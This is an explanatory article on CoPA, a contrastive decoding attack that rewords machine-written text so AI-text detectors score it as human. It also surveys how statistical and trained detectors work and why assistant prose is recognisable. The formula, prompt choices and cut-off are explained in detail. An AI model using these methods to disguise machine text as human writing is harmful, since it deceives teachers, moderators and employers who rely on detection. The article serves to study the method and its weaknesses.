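# Contrasting a human-styled prompt with a machine-styled one to make AI text harder to detect

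## What do AI-text detectors measure, and what does it mean to evade one?

An AI-text detector is a program that scores how likely it is that a language model wrote a given passage. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) lists academic integrity checks, content moderation and hiring among the current uses of these scores. Researchers have also tried to defeat detectors, often by having a second model reword the machine's text. *Your Language Model Can Secretly Write Like Humans* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a recent method of this kind, the Contrastive Paraphrase Attack (CoPA), which uses an ordinary language model to do the rewriting. CoPA gives the model two instructions, one to write as a person would and one chosen to bring out its most machine-like wording. At every word, it compares the model's probabilities under the two instructions and pushes the output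 away from the second.

### How a language model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns these logits into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. With z(v) for the logit of token v,

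p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The complete list of probabilities is the next-token distribution.

*Glimpse* (2024), a paper on running detectors with closed commercial models, gives an example of next-word probabilities after the single word "President": 0.37 for "Joe", 0.24 for "Biden", 0.11 for "Donald" and 0.28 for everything else combined. For the softmax to produce these probabilities, the logit of "Joe" must exceed that of "Biden" by 0.43 and that of "Donald" by 1.21. Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities. This is relevant to CoPA, which does its arithmetic on logits.

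The software then draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it, and repeats the computation on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Users can often adjust the draw. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) describes the common adjustments. The best known is temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. Lowering T from 1 to 0.5 makes "Joe" 2.4 times as likely as "Biden", up from 1.5 times. As T approaches zero, the chance of drawing the most likely token approaches 100%.

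A prompt is text placed before the passage. It shifts the logits for every token of the answer without changing the model's parameters. For example, "significant" is more likely to follow "The storm caused" when the prompt requests a formal incident report than when it requests a message to a friend. The same model therefore has a different next-token distribution for the same half-finished sentence under each prompt.

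### Scoring predictability

*RAID* (2024), a shared benchmark, sorts twelve detectors into metric-based, neural and commercial families. Most papers call the metric-based ones zero-shot or statistical detectors. These need no labelled examples. They run a language model over the finished text and record how probable each token was. This model is usually not the one that wrote the text.

Take the sentence "The storm caused significant damage" and a second wording, "The storm did awful damage". Suppose a scoring model gives the three words after "The storm" these probabilities and ranks, all invented for the illustration (rank 1 is the word the model considers likeliest at that point):

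| First wording | Probability | Rank | Second wording | Probability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| caused | 0.30 | 1 | did | 0.04 | 5 |
| significant | 0.25 | 2 | awful | 0.01 | 20 |
| damage | 0.80 | 1 | damage | 0.50 | 1 |

The products are 0.06 and 0.0002, so the first wording is 300 times as probable as the second. Products shrink as texts get longer, so detectors average the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which gives −0.94 for the first wording and −2.84 for the second. Perplexity is e raised to the negative of that average, which gives 2.6 and 17. This is roughly equivalent to choosing among 2.6 equally likely words at each step of the first wording and 17 at each step of the second. LogRank, another early score, averages the logarithms of the words' ranks, which gives 0.23 and 1.54. On either measure, the first wording looks more machine-made.

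A person could easily have written a short, predictable phrase, so the case for treating predictability as a sign of a machine is statistical. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fast-DetectGPT* that a model tends to choose high-probability words because it learned from the pooled writing of very many people, whereas an individual writer chooses words for what they mean in a particular situation. This difference is indistinguishable from chance over three words, but it can add up over a few hundred.

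A detector that relies on raw predictability can mistake AI text for human writing because it normally doesn't have the prompt. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) calls this the capybara problem. If someone asks a model for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, the answer is unsurprising given the request but very surprising without it, so a plain perplexity score classifies it as human. Later statistical detectors mostly try to correct for this by measuring a text's predictability against a baseline.

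*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compares a text with about a hundred slightly altered copies of it. To make each copy, it blanks out short spans totaling about 15% of the words and has a second model fill the gaps. If a model wrote the passage, the copies tend to be less probable under that model than the original, because the original is near a local peak of the model's probability function. Copies of a human passage may be more or less probable than the original. This signal is called probability curvature, after the shape of the peak.

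Fast-DetectGPT gets a similar signal without generating rewrites. It computes the average log-probability of the other tokens the model might have produced at each position, subtracts this average from the log-probability of the actual text, and divides the difference by the standard deviation. Bao and colleagues found that scores clustered around 3 for machine texts and around 0 for human texts. They also found that the method ran about 340 times faster than DetectGPT.

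Binoculars, a detector by Hans and colleagues, uses two closely related models. It divides the text's log-perplexity under one model by a "cross-perplexity", which measures how surprising the second model's predictions are to the first on the same text. A strange topic raises both numbers, so the ratio stays fairly steady. In their example, the capybara passage written by GPT-4 had a log-perplexity well above the average even for human writing. Its ratio was 0.73, and Binoculars labels a text machine-made if the ratio is below 0.901.

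### Rewriting tests and trained classifiers

Raidar doesn't need token probabilities, so it can be used with closed models that return only text. *RAIDAR* (Mao, Vondrick and colleagues, 2024) prompts a language model to polish or condense the passage, then counts the characters inserted, deleted and replaced. Models alter human text more. In one example, a chatty restaurant review came back almost wholly reworded, while a machine-written version of the same review lost only a few words. However, the amount of change that separates human from machine text varies between kinds of writing, and *Learning to Rewrite* (2024) reports that Raidar fails to generalise to new domains for that reason. A successor, *Learn-to-Distance* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), replaces the fixed count of edits with a distance measure learned from data.

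To build a trained detector, developers collect human and machine texts, label them, and fit a neural network classifier to tell the two apart, without specifying which features it should use. OpenAI released an early one, built on the language model RoBERTa, alongside GPT-2. The developers of RADAR, from 2023, trained a detector and a paraphrasing model against each other, so that the detector trained on text paraphrased to evade it. Commercial services such as GPTZero and Pangram also use classifiers, which outsiders can query but not inspect.

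These classifiers can be very accurate on text that resembles their training data and much less accurate on other text. Dubois and colleagues trained a RoBERTa classifier that reached at least 95% accuracy on every sampling method they tried. When they replaced the human news articles in the test with news from another source and left the machine texts unchanged, average accuracy fell to 72%. The classifier had evidently relied partly on features specific to the human articles in its training data.

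### Two ways of counting success

Every detector returns a number, and somebody has to choose the threshold beyond which a text counts as machine-written. A threshold that catches more machine texts also falsely accuses more people. *AEyeDE* (2026), a paper proposing a newer detector, calls false accusations unacceptable in academic or forensic settings. Many papers therefore fix the share of human texts flagged (the false-positive rate), often at 1% or 5%, and report the share of machine texts flagged at the same threshold (the detection rate). Shill and Nandi split their human documents in half and set the threshold so that 1% of the first half scored above it. They then took all measurements on the other half, which guards against a threshold that suits only the texts used to choose it.

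The other common figure, AUROC, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores above a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score human text higher than machine text.

With 100 human and 100 machine texts there are 10,000 possible pairs, and AUROC is the share of pairs in which the machine text scores higher than the human one. Suppose detector A scores 50 of the machine texts above every human text, and each of the remaining 50 above half of the human texts and below the other half. Detector B scores every machine text above 90 of the human texts but below the other ten, which might be stiff official letters.

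| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 50 × 100 + 50 × 50 = 7,500 | 100 × 90 = 9,000 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Machine texts flagged at 1% false positives | 50 | 0 |
| Machine texts flagged at 5% false positives | 50 | 0 |
| Machine texts flagged at 10% false positives | 50 | 100 |

Detector B has the better AUROC, but it is useless to a university that will tolerate only one false accusation in a hundred, because any threshold that catches even one machine text also flags at least ten people.

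Real detectors show the same disagreement between AUROC and detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) tested RADAR on passages of US federal prose and on machine rewrites of them. Its AUROC of 0.72 seems serviceable, but at a 5% false-positive rate it flagged 4.3% of the rewrites, so it was slightly less likely to flag a machine text than a human one. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When Shill and Nandi ran machine texts through DIPPER, a paraphrasing model from 2023, the AUROC of Binoculars rose from 0.85 to 0.94 while its detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 74% to 68%. Readers therefore need to know which measure is behind a claim that a method defeats a detector.

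A detector's false-positive rate holds for the human texts used to set its threshold and can be very different on others. Shill and Nandi found that a RADAR threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary human documents flagged 61% of human texts cut to 50 words. Measuring very low rates also requires very large samples. Hans and colleagues report results at a rate of 0.01%, which is one human text in 10,000.

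### Where the signals stand in 2026

In 2024, Hans and colleagues reported that Binoculars flagged over 90% of ChatGPT samples at that 0.01% rate. In two papers from November 2026, Binoculars and another statistical detector, Fast-DetectGPT, did worse than chance on newer text. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight statistical detectors on GEN, a benchmark of human texts and unedited model output. Average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.43, Binoculars 0.46 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.47, all slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Wang and colleagues used two 2026 models, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, to rewrite official prose in a deliberately stereotyped AI style. Binoculars scored 0.37 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.39, which means they tended to rate the rewrites as more human than the human texts. That test had only 38 passages, and rewrites of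 human originals are harder to detect than text a model composes itself.

Nobody has a settled explanation, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge this about their own result. The scoring model may be partly responsible, since both papers used Falcon-7B, which is several generations old. But its age cannot fully explain the results, because Tang and colleagues, using plain log-probabilities from Falcon-7B, got an AUROC of 0.03 on text from GPT-OSS-20B and 0.78 on text from the larger GPT-OSS-120B. Whether predictable text is a sign of machine writing therefore depends on which model wrote the text and which model scores it.

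Token probabilities can still help detect machine text, though. Tang and colleagues' detector scores each token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the token immediately before it. It then tests whether the fuller context raised the token's probability by more than expected under the scoring model. On GEN, it reached an AUROC of 0.94 and flagged 80% of machine texts at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 24% for Binoculars.

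When more than one person or model has worked on a text, "machine-written" can refer to the origin of its content or to who chose its final wording. Perrone and Romano (2026) separate the two in *ARB*. They had four open models write texts from scratch and also rewrite 1,800 human ones. At a 1% false-positive rate, Binoculars flagged 93.5% of the texts written from scratch but only 15.1% of the rewritten human texts, and Fast-DetectGPT dropped from 91.2% to 30.8%, although a model had chosen the final wording in both cases. The detector of Tang and colleagues is much better at identifying origin than final wording. On a benchmark that includes edited texts, its AUROC was 0.89 for telling who wrote the first draft and 0.66 for telling who produced the final wording. The distinction matters for evasion because rewording a machine text doesn't change where its content came from.

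### Paraphrase attacks and surrogate detectors

A paraphrase attack rewords a machine-written text, keeping its meaning, so that a detector no longer flags it. Fang and colleagues describe a detector that gives any text a score between 0 and 1, with a higher score meaning the text is more likely machine-written. The attacker takes a text produced by a source model and uses the same model or another one to reword it until the score drops.

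Evading a detector means preserving the text's meaning and fluency as well as lowering its score, because a low score alone is easy to get. Dubois and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of a small model from 0.9 to 1.1, and the AUROC of Binoculars fell from 0.94 to 0.02. But the text's perplexity was then 612, against 14 for human writing, and at such settings the output began to turn into nonsense. Because the text was so much less predictable than human writing, a second threshold for implausibly surprising text would have caught it.

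Whether a text evades detection also depends on the detector and the threshold. Wang and colleagues passed their AI-styled rewrites through an open humanizer, a model built to make machine text read as human, and scored the results with several detectors. One was Jev, a general-purpose decision model that they simply asked who had produced each text. Humanizing lowered Jev's AUROC from 0.94 to 0.86, but raised that of Binoculars from 0.54 to 0.65 and that of Fast-DetectGPT from 0.57 to 0.69. The same rewriting made the text harder for one detector to recognise and easier for two others, so calling a text undetectable means little unless the detector is specified.

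Some attacks replace words, search for prompts or train a rewriting model to lower the score of a detector the attacker can run. This detector is a surrogate for the one the attacker wants to evade. Its scores guide the attack, but the attack may end up exploiting quirks of the surrogate that the target doesn't share. Other attacks, including CoPA, use no surrogate. DIPPER rewrites whole passages this way, and the simplest approach is to tell a language model to rephrase the text in a human style.

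Fang and colleagues present this as a practical advantage because they consider access to a surrogate a strong assumption. That is reasonable for commercial services but less so for open detectors, since all nine that Shill and Nandi tested run from public checkpoints that anyone with suitable hardware can download. CoPA is also not fully independent of detectors. It queries none while rewriting, but Fang and colleagues used Fast-DetectGPT to compare candidate machine-styled prompts, looking for one whose output would score as strongly machine-made.

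## Why is a model's default writing recognisable as machine writing?

CoPA pushes text away from a model's machine style, so the model must have a recognisable way of writing when the prompt does not ask for another. Some frequent users can spot this style unaided. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports on five annotators who often wrote with language models and were selected for their accuracy. Their majority vote misjudged one article in 300, without any training or feedback. Of the detectors tested on the same articles, only Pangram did about as well.

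### What the style consists of

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, gave six models roughly the first 500 words of thousands of human texts, including news stories, academic articles, fiction and podcast transcripts. Each model wrote the next 500 words, and the researchers compared its use of 66 grammatical and rhetorical features with that in the human author's own continuation. GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as people did. An example is "leaning on his agility" in a sentence about a boxer who "dances around the ring". It also used 2.1 times as many nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development".

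GPT-4o's vocabulary also differed from that of the human authors. It used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as they did and "tapestry" 155 times as often, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. Both words would fit in a novel, but they stand out because the model also used them in genres where people rarely do.

The prompts in this study asked the models to match the style, tone and diction of the opening, but the models kept their dense, noun-heavy style even when continuing informal speech. This gives some reason to doubt that asking a model to write like a person will be enough. CoPA tries to make up for this by contrasting that request with a machine-styled prompt.

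Models show the same habits when they rewrite human text. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), three models revising human essay drafts cut pronouns by 40–60% and increased adjectives by 57–90%. Even when the researchers asked for minimal edits, pronouns fell by 31–56%. People revising their own drafts typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

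The markers vary by model. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), published by the marketing firm Graphite, found that GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, and other well-known AI markers 29% less often than human writers. But it described things by what they are not 12 times as often. Claude made "less X, more Y" comparisons 82 times as often as people, and Gemini used intensifiers 13 times as often. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) also found notable differences between frontier models, as well as some shared habits. Compared with paraphrases of their own text, the models overused nouns turned into verbs and sentences whose subject is a thing rather than a person.

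A fixed list of suspicious words would therefore go out of date quickly. CoPA does not need such a list because it takes the machine style from the probabilities of whichever model does the rewriting.

### Base models and assistants

Developers build an assistant in two broad stages. They first train a base model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, most of it written by people. This model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions, so developers then post-train it to follow instructions. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by training that rewards preferred or correct answers. Many papers call the result an instruction-tuned model.

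Developers have released both the base and post-trained versions of some open models, so researchers can compare them. Reinhart and colleagues did this with Llama 3 and found that the base models used most stylistic features at close to human rates, while the post-trained models strayed much further from those rates. The 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models had much the same style. If the style were just a sign of limited ability, the larger model should have had less of it.

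Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, tested how commercial detectors score text from base and post-trained models. They took the first sentence of each of 256 human-written and 256 AI-generated passages from the same kinds of source, such as news, encyclopedia articles and abstracts. The base and post-trained versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B each continued every sentence once. The researchers then removed the opening sentence and recorded the probability that GPTZero and Pangram each assigned to a human author.

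| Llama-3-8B continuing human sentences | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Post-trained model | 30.3% | 17.1% |

These are average probabilities, so they do not directly give the share of texts that detectors would flag. The gap was similar for Qwen3-8B and for continuations of AI-generated sentences. Human openings made the continuations look slightly more human than AI openings did, even though the detectors never saw the openings. A model tends to continue in the style of the text before it, which works against any paraphrase attack, including CoPA, because the text to be reworded is always machine-written.

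Xu and colleagues tied the difference more closely to post-training by training the post-trained models again on web text, using plain next-token prediction. The models' continuations regained much of the human-likeness lost in post-training. The architecture and size had not changed, so neither can explain the post-trained models' low scores.

### A larger comparison

A single opening sentence does little to constrain what a model writes next, so the base and post-trained versions may have written about different topics. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, controlled for more of this. They took 100 human texts in each of five domains and cut each one after its first 75 to 100 tokens. They then compared the human author's continuation with those of a base model and its post-trained version. They excluded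 machine continuations that differed in length from the human one by more than 20%, as well as base-model texts that had broken down into repetition or nonsense.

Their first measure was overlap with a reference collection of about 600 billion tokens of public text, nearly all from before 2023. For each word in a continuation, they found the longest run of words starting there that also appears in the collection, and averaged the lengths. Suppose the text is "the cat sat quietly", and the collection contains "the cat sat" and "quietly" but not "sat quietly". The runs are 3, 2, 1 and 1 words long, and the average is 1.75. A higher average means the text contains longer stretches that somebody has already written.

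| Average matching run, in words | Human | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.22 | 8.82 | 6.25 |
| Creative fiction | 10.27 | 6.76 | 5.16 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.11 | 5.11 | 4.78 |
| College essays | 10.73 | 5.70 | 4.87 |
| News articles | 11.74 | 7.78 | 5.34 |

The order is the same in all five domains, but in every row the base model is closer to its post-trained version than to the human author. The human figures are probably inflated, because the collection draws on some of the same sources as the human passages. This does not affect the comparison between the two machine columns, where the difference ranges from substantial in abstracts and news to slight in opinion pieces.

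Detectors separated the two versions far more sharply. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts and 9.2% of the base models', while GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Anand and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5 on each service's own score rather than a threshold set to a chosen false-positive rate, but no plausible change of threshold would remove a gap that large.

The prompts account for some of the difference between base and post-trained models. Base models continue documents and assistants respond to requests, so the researchers gave the base models the raw opening and the post-trained models a request that named the topic and the opening words. When both versions were given the same raw text, post-trained output was still flagged more often, by 89.9 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B, 50.7 for Llama-3.1-8B and 30.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. The assistant style therefore depends a good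 deal on how the user prompts the model, especially for Qwen. CoPA relies on this dependence, since it changes only the prompt.

### What the detectors recognise

GPTZero and Pangram largely recognise the assistant style rather than machine authorship itself. They catch nearly all of the text that assistants write but little of what base models write, even though both are machines.

Detectors probably recognise a model's default writing because they are trained on writing like it. In *Seeing in Pangram Space*, Pangram lists models whose output appears in samples from its training data, among them several releases of Claude and GPT. A classifier that learns to separate human writing from assistants' output can do so without learning what assistants and base models have in common. In *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection*, Dhingra and Pruthi (2026) found that text from base models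 of roughly 7 to 30 billion parameters generally passes a newer version of Pangram too, and they note that the company treats such text as outside the detector's scope. This is a sensible commercial choice, as hardly anyone writes an essay with a base model.

The continuations that the detectors judged human were mostly the worse ones, so a "human" verdict doesn't show that a text is well written. Anand and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare a sample of the continuations in pairs. Counting ties as half a win, post-trained text beat base-model text in about 94% of comparisons for fluency and 97% for relevance.

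Base-model text also carries traces of its origin. Reinhart and colleagues trained simple classifiers on their 66 features, and even the least successful type told Llama base-model text from human text about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But these traces did not carry over to scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5, where classifiers trained on base-model text did no better than chance. Classifiers trained on text from post-trained models did somewhat better than chance on the same abstracts.

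Unlike the other detectors, Fast-DetectGPT did not flag post-trained text more often than base-model text. Anand and colleagues attribute this to unreliability, because it also flagged more human texts. Unreliability can't fully explain the result, since Binoculars was less accurate in their own evaluation (81.5% against 87.5%) and still flagged post-trained text more often. Fast-DetectGPT may respond to any text whose words a model drew according to its probabilities, whether that model is a base model or an assistant. But Binoculars works on a similar principle, so this explanation is also incomplete. This matters for CoPA because Fang and colleagues used Fast-DetectGPT to choose their machine-styled prompt, and the prompt that scores as most machine-made on that detector may not be the one that best brings out the assistant style.

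### A direction inside the model

If post-training adds a style, that style should leave some trace in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between reading a text and producing logits. One can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a consistent difference between two kinds of writing as a direction in that space. Anand and colleagues tested whether a single direction accounted for the difference between a base model and its post-trained version.

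In many models, a single direction accounted for much of what made the default writing recognisable. When the researchers suppressed that direction, the share of texts that Pangram flagged fell by 73 to 98 percentage points in seven of eleven post-trained models. In the four models where they also tried random directions, no random direction lowered the share by more than 1.6 points. The Pangram figures are the most favourable because the researchers had used Pangram to select the direction. The share that Binoculars flagged fell in nine of the eleven models, by 4 to 59 points.

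The test failed for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Tulu-3-8B, where Pangram's detection rate fell by only about 6 points and Binoculars' rate rose. The effect was also weak in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B (10 points), and moderate in Mistral-7B (36 points).

Tulu is the most informative of these cases. Its developers started from the same base model as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for which the test worked well, so the difference must lie in the post-training. An earlier version of Tulu, trained only with supervised fine-tuning, responded strongly, and Pangram's rate fell by 51 to 59 points on essays, fiction and abstracts. The later stages of training seem to have made the style harder to isolate. Anand and colleagues say that a single direction does not fully account for the style.

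Suppressing the direction usually made the prose plainer, but it also affected more than style. A description of rain lost its "majestic cumulonimbus" and became short, direct sentences. An essay on Chinese cultural values lost its polish but also became ungrammatical, and stronger suppression did more damage to fluency and relevance. Machine style and competent writing overlap inside these models, so any method that subtracts the style risks removing some of the competence. The finding supports CoPA only indirectly, since CoPA compares two prompts given to one model and subtracts logits.

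### How far the evidence reaches

Post-training does not strengthen every marker. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared ten essays from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with ten from the post-trained version. The base model produced four em dashes in 8,186 words and the post-trained model none in 9,241. Four dashes are weak evidence, but the result fits the low rate that Druck reports for GPT-6 Astra. Developers can train a habit out of a model as well as into it. Xu and colleagues do not settle whether post-training must leave a detectable trace or whether better procedures could avoid it.

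Base models do not always do better on style. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) measured how well models reproduce the differences between genres. A base version of Llama 3.1 did best overall, and the oldest base model tested also did very well. GPT-3.5 Turbo, run as a text-completion model, did very well at one sampling temperature but came second to last at another. A later paper from the same project, *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), concludes that base models generally do better but that there is no single "AI language".

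The models are also small. Xu and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions at 8 billion parameters. Anand and colleagues ran detectors on continuations from models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest model in their internal test had 32 billion. Nobody outside the laboratories can repeat the comparison on the assistants most people use, because developers of frontier models now rarely release the base versions, as Dhingra and Pruthi point out. They add that developers increasingly mix machine-written text into the early stages of training, so a new base model may already have some of the assistant style.

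## How does contrasting two prompts change the next word?

CoPA leaves the rewriting model's parameters unchanged and adjusts only its probabilities for the next token, one step at a time.

### One step of the rewrite

Suppose a model is partway through rewriting a machine-written news story, and the rewrite so far ends with "After months of planning, the research team finally". The model takes the human-styled prompt, the original story and the unfinished rewrite as input, and computes a logit for every possible next token. It then does the same with the machine-styled prompt instead. Nothing else changes, so any difference between the two sets of logits comes from the prompts.

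Write z_h(v) for the logit of token v under the human-styled prompt and z_m(v) for its logit under the machine-styled one. Fang and colleagues combine them as

z_c(v) = (1 + λ) z_h(v) − λ z_m(v),

which is the same as

z_c(v) = z_h(v) + λ [z_h(v) − z_m(v)].

For each possible next token, CoPA subtracts the machine-styled logit from the human-styled one, multiplies the difference by the contrast strength, λ, and adds the result to the human-styled logit. At λ = 0, the machine-styled prompt has no effect. Fang and colleagues used λ = 0.5 in their main experiments, which adds half of the difference.

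The softmax turns the combined logits into probabilities, and the software randomly samples one token from them. It then adds that token to the unfinished rewrite in both runs, so each choice affects what the model predicts next under both prompts.

### The effect on probabilities

The formula is easier to interpret in terms of probabilities. By the definition of the softmax, the logarithm of a token's probability is its logit minus a number that is the same for every token in that run. Only differences between logits matter, so log-probabilities can replace logits in the formula:

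log p_c(v) = (1 + λ) log p_h(v) − λ log p_m(v) + constant.

Raising e to the power of each side gives

p_c(v) = p_h(v) × [p_h(v) / p_m(v)]^λ / Z,

where Z is the total of the product in the numerator over all tokens, which makes the results add up to 1. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give the same derivation for a contrast between two models. Each token starts with its human-styled probability. The formula then multiplies this by a factor above 1 if the token is likelier under the human-styled prompt, and below 1 if it is likelier under the machine-styled prompt.

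Fang and colleagues illustrate the method with the verb "embarked", which language models are known to overuse. Suppose that only three words could follow "the research team finally", with these invented probabilities, and that λ is 0.5, so that the factor is the square root of the ratio:

| Word | Human-styled | Machine-styled | Ratio | Square root | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
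| began | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.50 | 1.58 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| embarked | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| started | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

The products add up to 1.27, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The chance of "embarked" falls by about half, from 0.30 to 0.15. The model would still produce the word about once in every six or seven draws.

Because of the division by 1.27, a word becomes more likely overall only if it is more than about 1.6 times as likely under the human-styled prompt as under the machine-styled one, since the square root of that ratio must exceed 1.27. A word that was 1.5 times as likely under the human-styled prompt would become slightly less likely overall.

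Where the two prompts give the same probabilities, every ratio is 1 and the contrast changes nothing. This distinguishes it from a temperature adjustment. If the machine-styled run gave all three words equal probability, the formula would simply raise the human-styled probabilities to the power 1.5 and rescale them, which is the same as lowering the temperature to 0.67. The probabilities would then be 0.58 for "began", 0.27 for "embarked" and 0.15 for "started". The words would stay in the same order, whereas the contrast moves "started" above "embarked".

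### Rare words and the cut-off

The formula depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which can be large even when both are tiny. Suppose the model could also write "scampered", with a probability of 0.001 under the human-styled prompt and 0.00001 under the machine-styled one. The ratio is 100, and multiplying 0.001 by its square root, 10, gives 0.01. Rescaling reduces this to 0.0078, nearly eight times the original 0.001. If one such word were available at every step of a 300-token rewrite, about two would appear on average, compared with 0.3 without the contrast. In practice, several such words may be available at each step.

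*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) describes a more extreme form of this problem. The method subtracts a small model's log-probabilities from a large model's and looks for the text with the greatest difference. In one example, the correct next token was "1961". The large model gave the stray token "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion, but the small model gave it a probability tens of thousands of times lower, so "NetMessage" had the highest score.

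CoPA's formula is less fragile because it still multiplies by the human-styled probability. With the same two probabilities and λ = 0.5, "NetMessage" would have a chance of less than one in a million. The main risk for CoPA comes from words like "scampered", which are unlikely but not extremely so.

Li and colleagues fixed this with a cut-off that depends on how confident the large model is. They kept only tokens at least α times as probable as the most likely token, with α set to 0.1. In the example above, the most likely word has a probability of 0.50, so the threshold would be 0.05, which would keep all three ordinary verbs and remove "scampered". When the large model is nearly certain, only one token remains. After "unic", for instance, both of their models gave a probability of about 0.99 to the piece that completes "unicorn", and the cut-off removed everything else.

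Fang and colleagues apply this rule to the human-styled probabilities but set α 10,000 times lower, at 0.00001. The threshold in the example is then 0.000005. "Scampered" is 200 times above it and stays in the draw with its inflated probability. They describe the rule as restricting the choice to a more reliable pool of tokens, but at this setting it removes only the far tail of the distribution, where each token's probability is negligible and only the combined probability could matter. That fits their finding that removing the cut-off altogether changed the results only modestly.

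A stricter cut-off would probably make the rewrites easier to detect. Removing unlikely words makes a text more predictable, and most statistical detectors test for predictability. Fang and colleagues found that restricting word sampling in other ways made the rewrites easier to detect. Unlikely words can make a rewrite less coherent, but they may also help it pass as human.

### What the two prompts ask for

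The human-styled prompt asks the model to put the passage in an informal, personal register and keep its meaning. Fang and colleagues report that this led to more varied writing than just asking the model to sound human. This style is narrower than the name "human-styled" suggests, because people also write contracts, abstracts and official notices, and much of that writing would be improbable under a prompt that asks for a casual tone. Fang and colleagues also tried prompts for general and academic writing.

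The machine-styled prompt has the model reproduce the passage word for word, because Fang and colleagues reason that the original already has the strongest machine characteristics. When a second model rewords it, the habits of the two models mix, and the result is often harder to detect. A prompt for an ordinary paraphrase would therefore give a weaker example of machine style. Fang and colleagues also tried the more obvious approach of asking for the tone of an AI assistant.

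A prompt to copy the original affects the next word differently from a prompt to write in a certain style. While the rewrite runs parallel to the original, the model can be almost certain of the next word under the copying prompt, because that word is in the passage. Suppose the next word in the original is a place name, "Newbury". Its probability is 0.95 under the human-styled prompt and 0.999 under the copying prompt, and a single alternative has the remaining probability in each case, 0.05 and 0.001. At λ = 0.5, the formula raises the alternative's probability from 5% to 28%, although "Newbury" is by far the more likely word under both prompts. CoPA's cut-off would still allow the alternative, but Li and colleagues' setting would exclude it, because 0.05 is less than a tenth of 0.95.

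The method is meant to push the rewrite away from original wording such as "embarked", but the same push could introduce an error into a name, a date or a quantity. These figures are again invented. The effect should weaken once the rewrite has reordered the material and the copying prompt no longer points to an obvious next word. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that a rewrite can drift from the original meaning and that users may have to generate several versions. They attribute this to using a general-purpose model, but they also warn that the subtraction itself can penalise reasonable tokens and reward unrelated ones, which is why they added the cut-off.

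The copying prompt also makes it less clear that CoPA subtracts a machine style. Contrasting against this prompt lowers the probability of the original's wording whatever its style, so it would also push a rewrite away from a human-written original. In the main experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote the passages and Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, rewrote them. The probabilities in the machine-styled run came from Qwen, but they would largely have followed GPT-3.5's choice of words.

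Contrasting with a copying prompt could reinforce Qwen's own habits. Suppose Qwen, the rewriting model, tends to use "pivotal" and the original passage does not contain the word. The copying prompt would give "pivotal" a very low probability, so the contrast would make it more likely. Using a prompt for an assistant's tone instead would be more likely to lower the word's probability. How often this happens has to be tested, and Fang and colleagues' comparison of prompts favoured copying.

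### Where the formula comes from

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) used this arithmetic in *DExperts*, before CoPA, to make a language model's output less toxic. They trained an "anti-expert" model on toxic online comments and an "expert" model on non-toxic ones. At each step, they took the logits of the main model, GPT-2, and added a multiple of the difference between the expert's logits and the anti-expert's.

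They also tried a version without a separate expert, using GPT-2 in that role. The combined logits are (1 + α) times GPT-2's minus α times the anti-expert's, where α is the strength of the contrast. CoPA uses the same coefficients, with the human-styled run in place of GPT-2 and the machine-styled run in place of the anti-expert.

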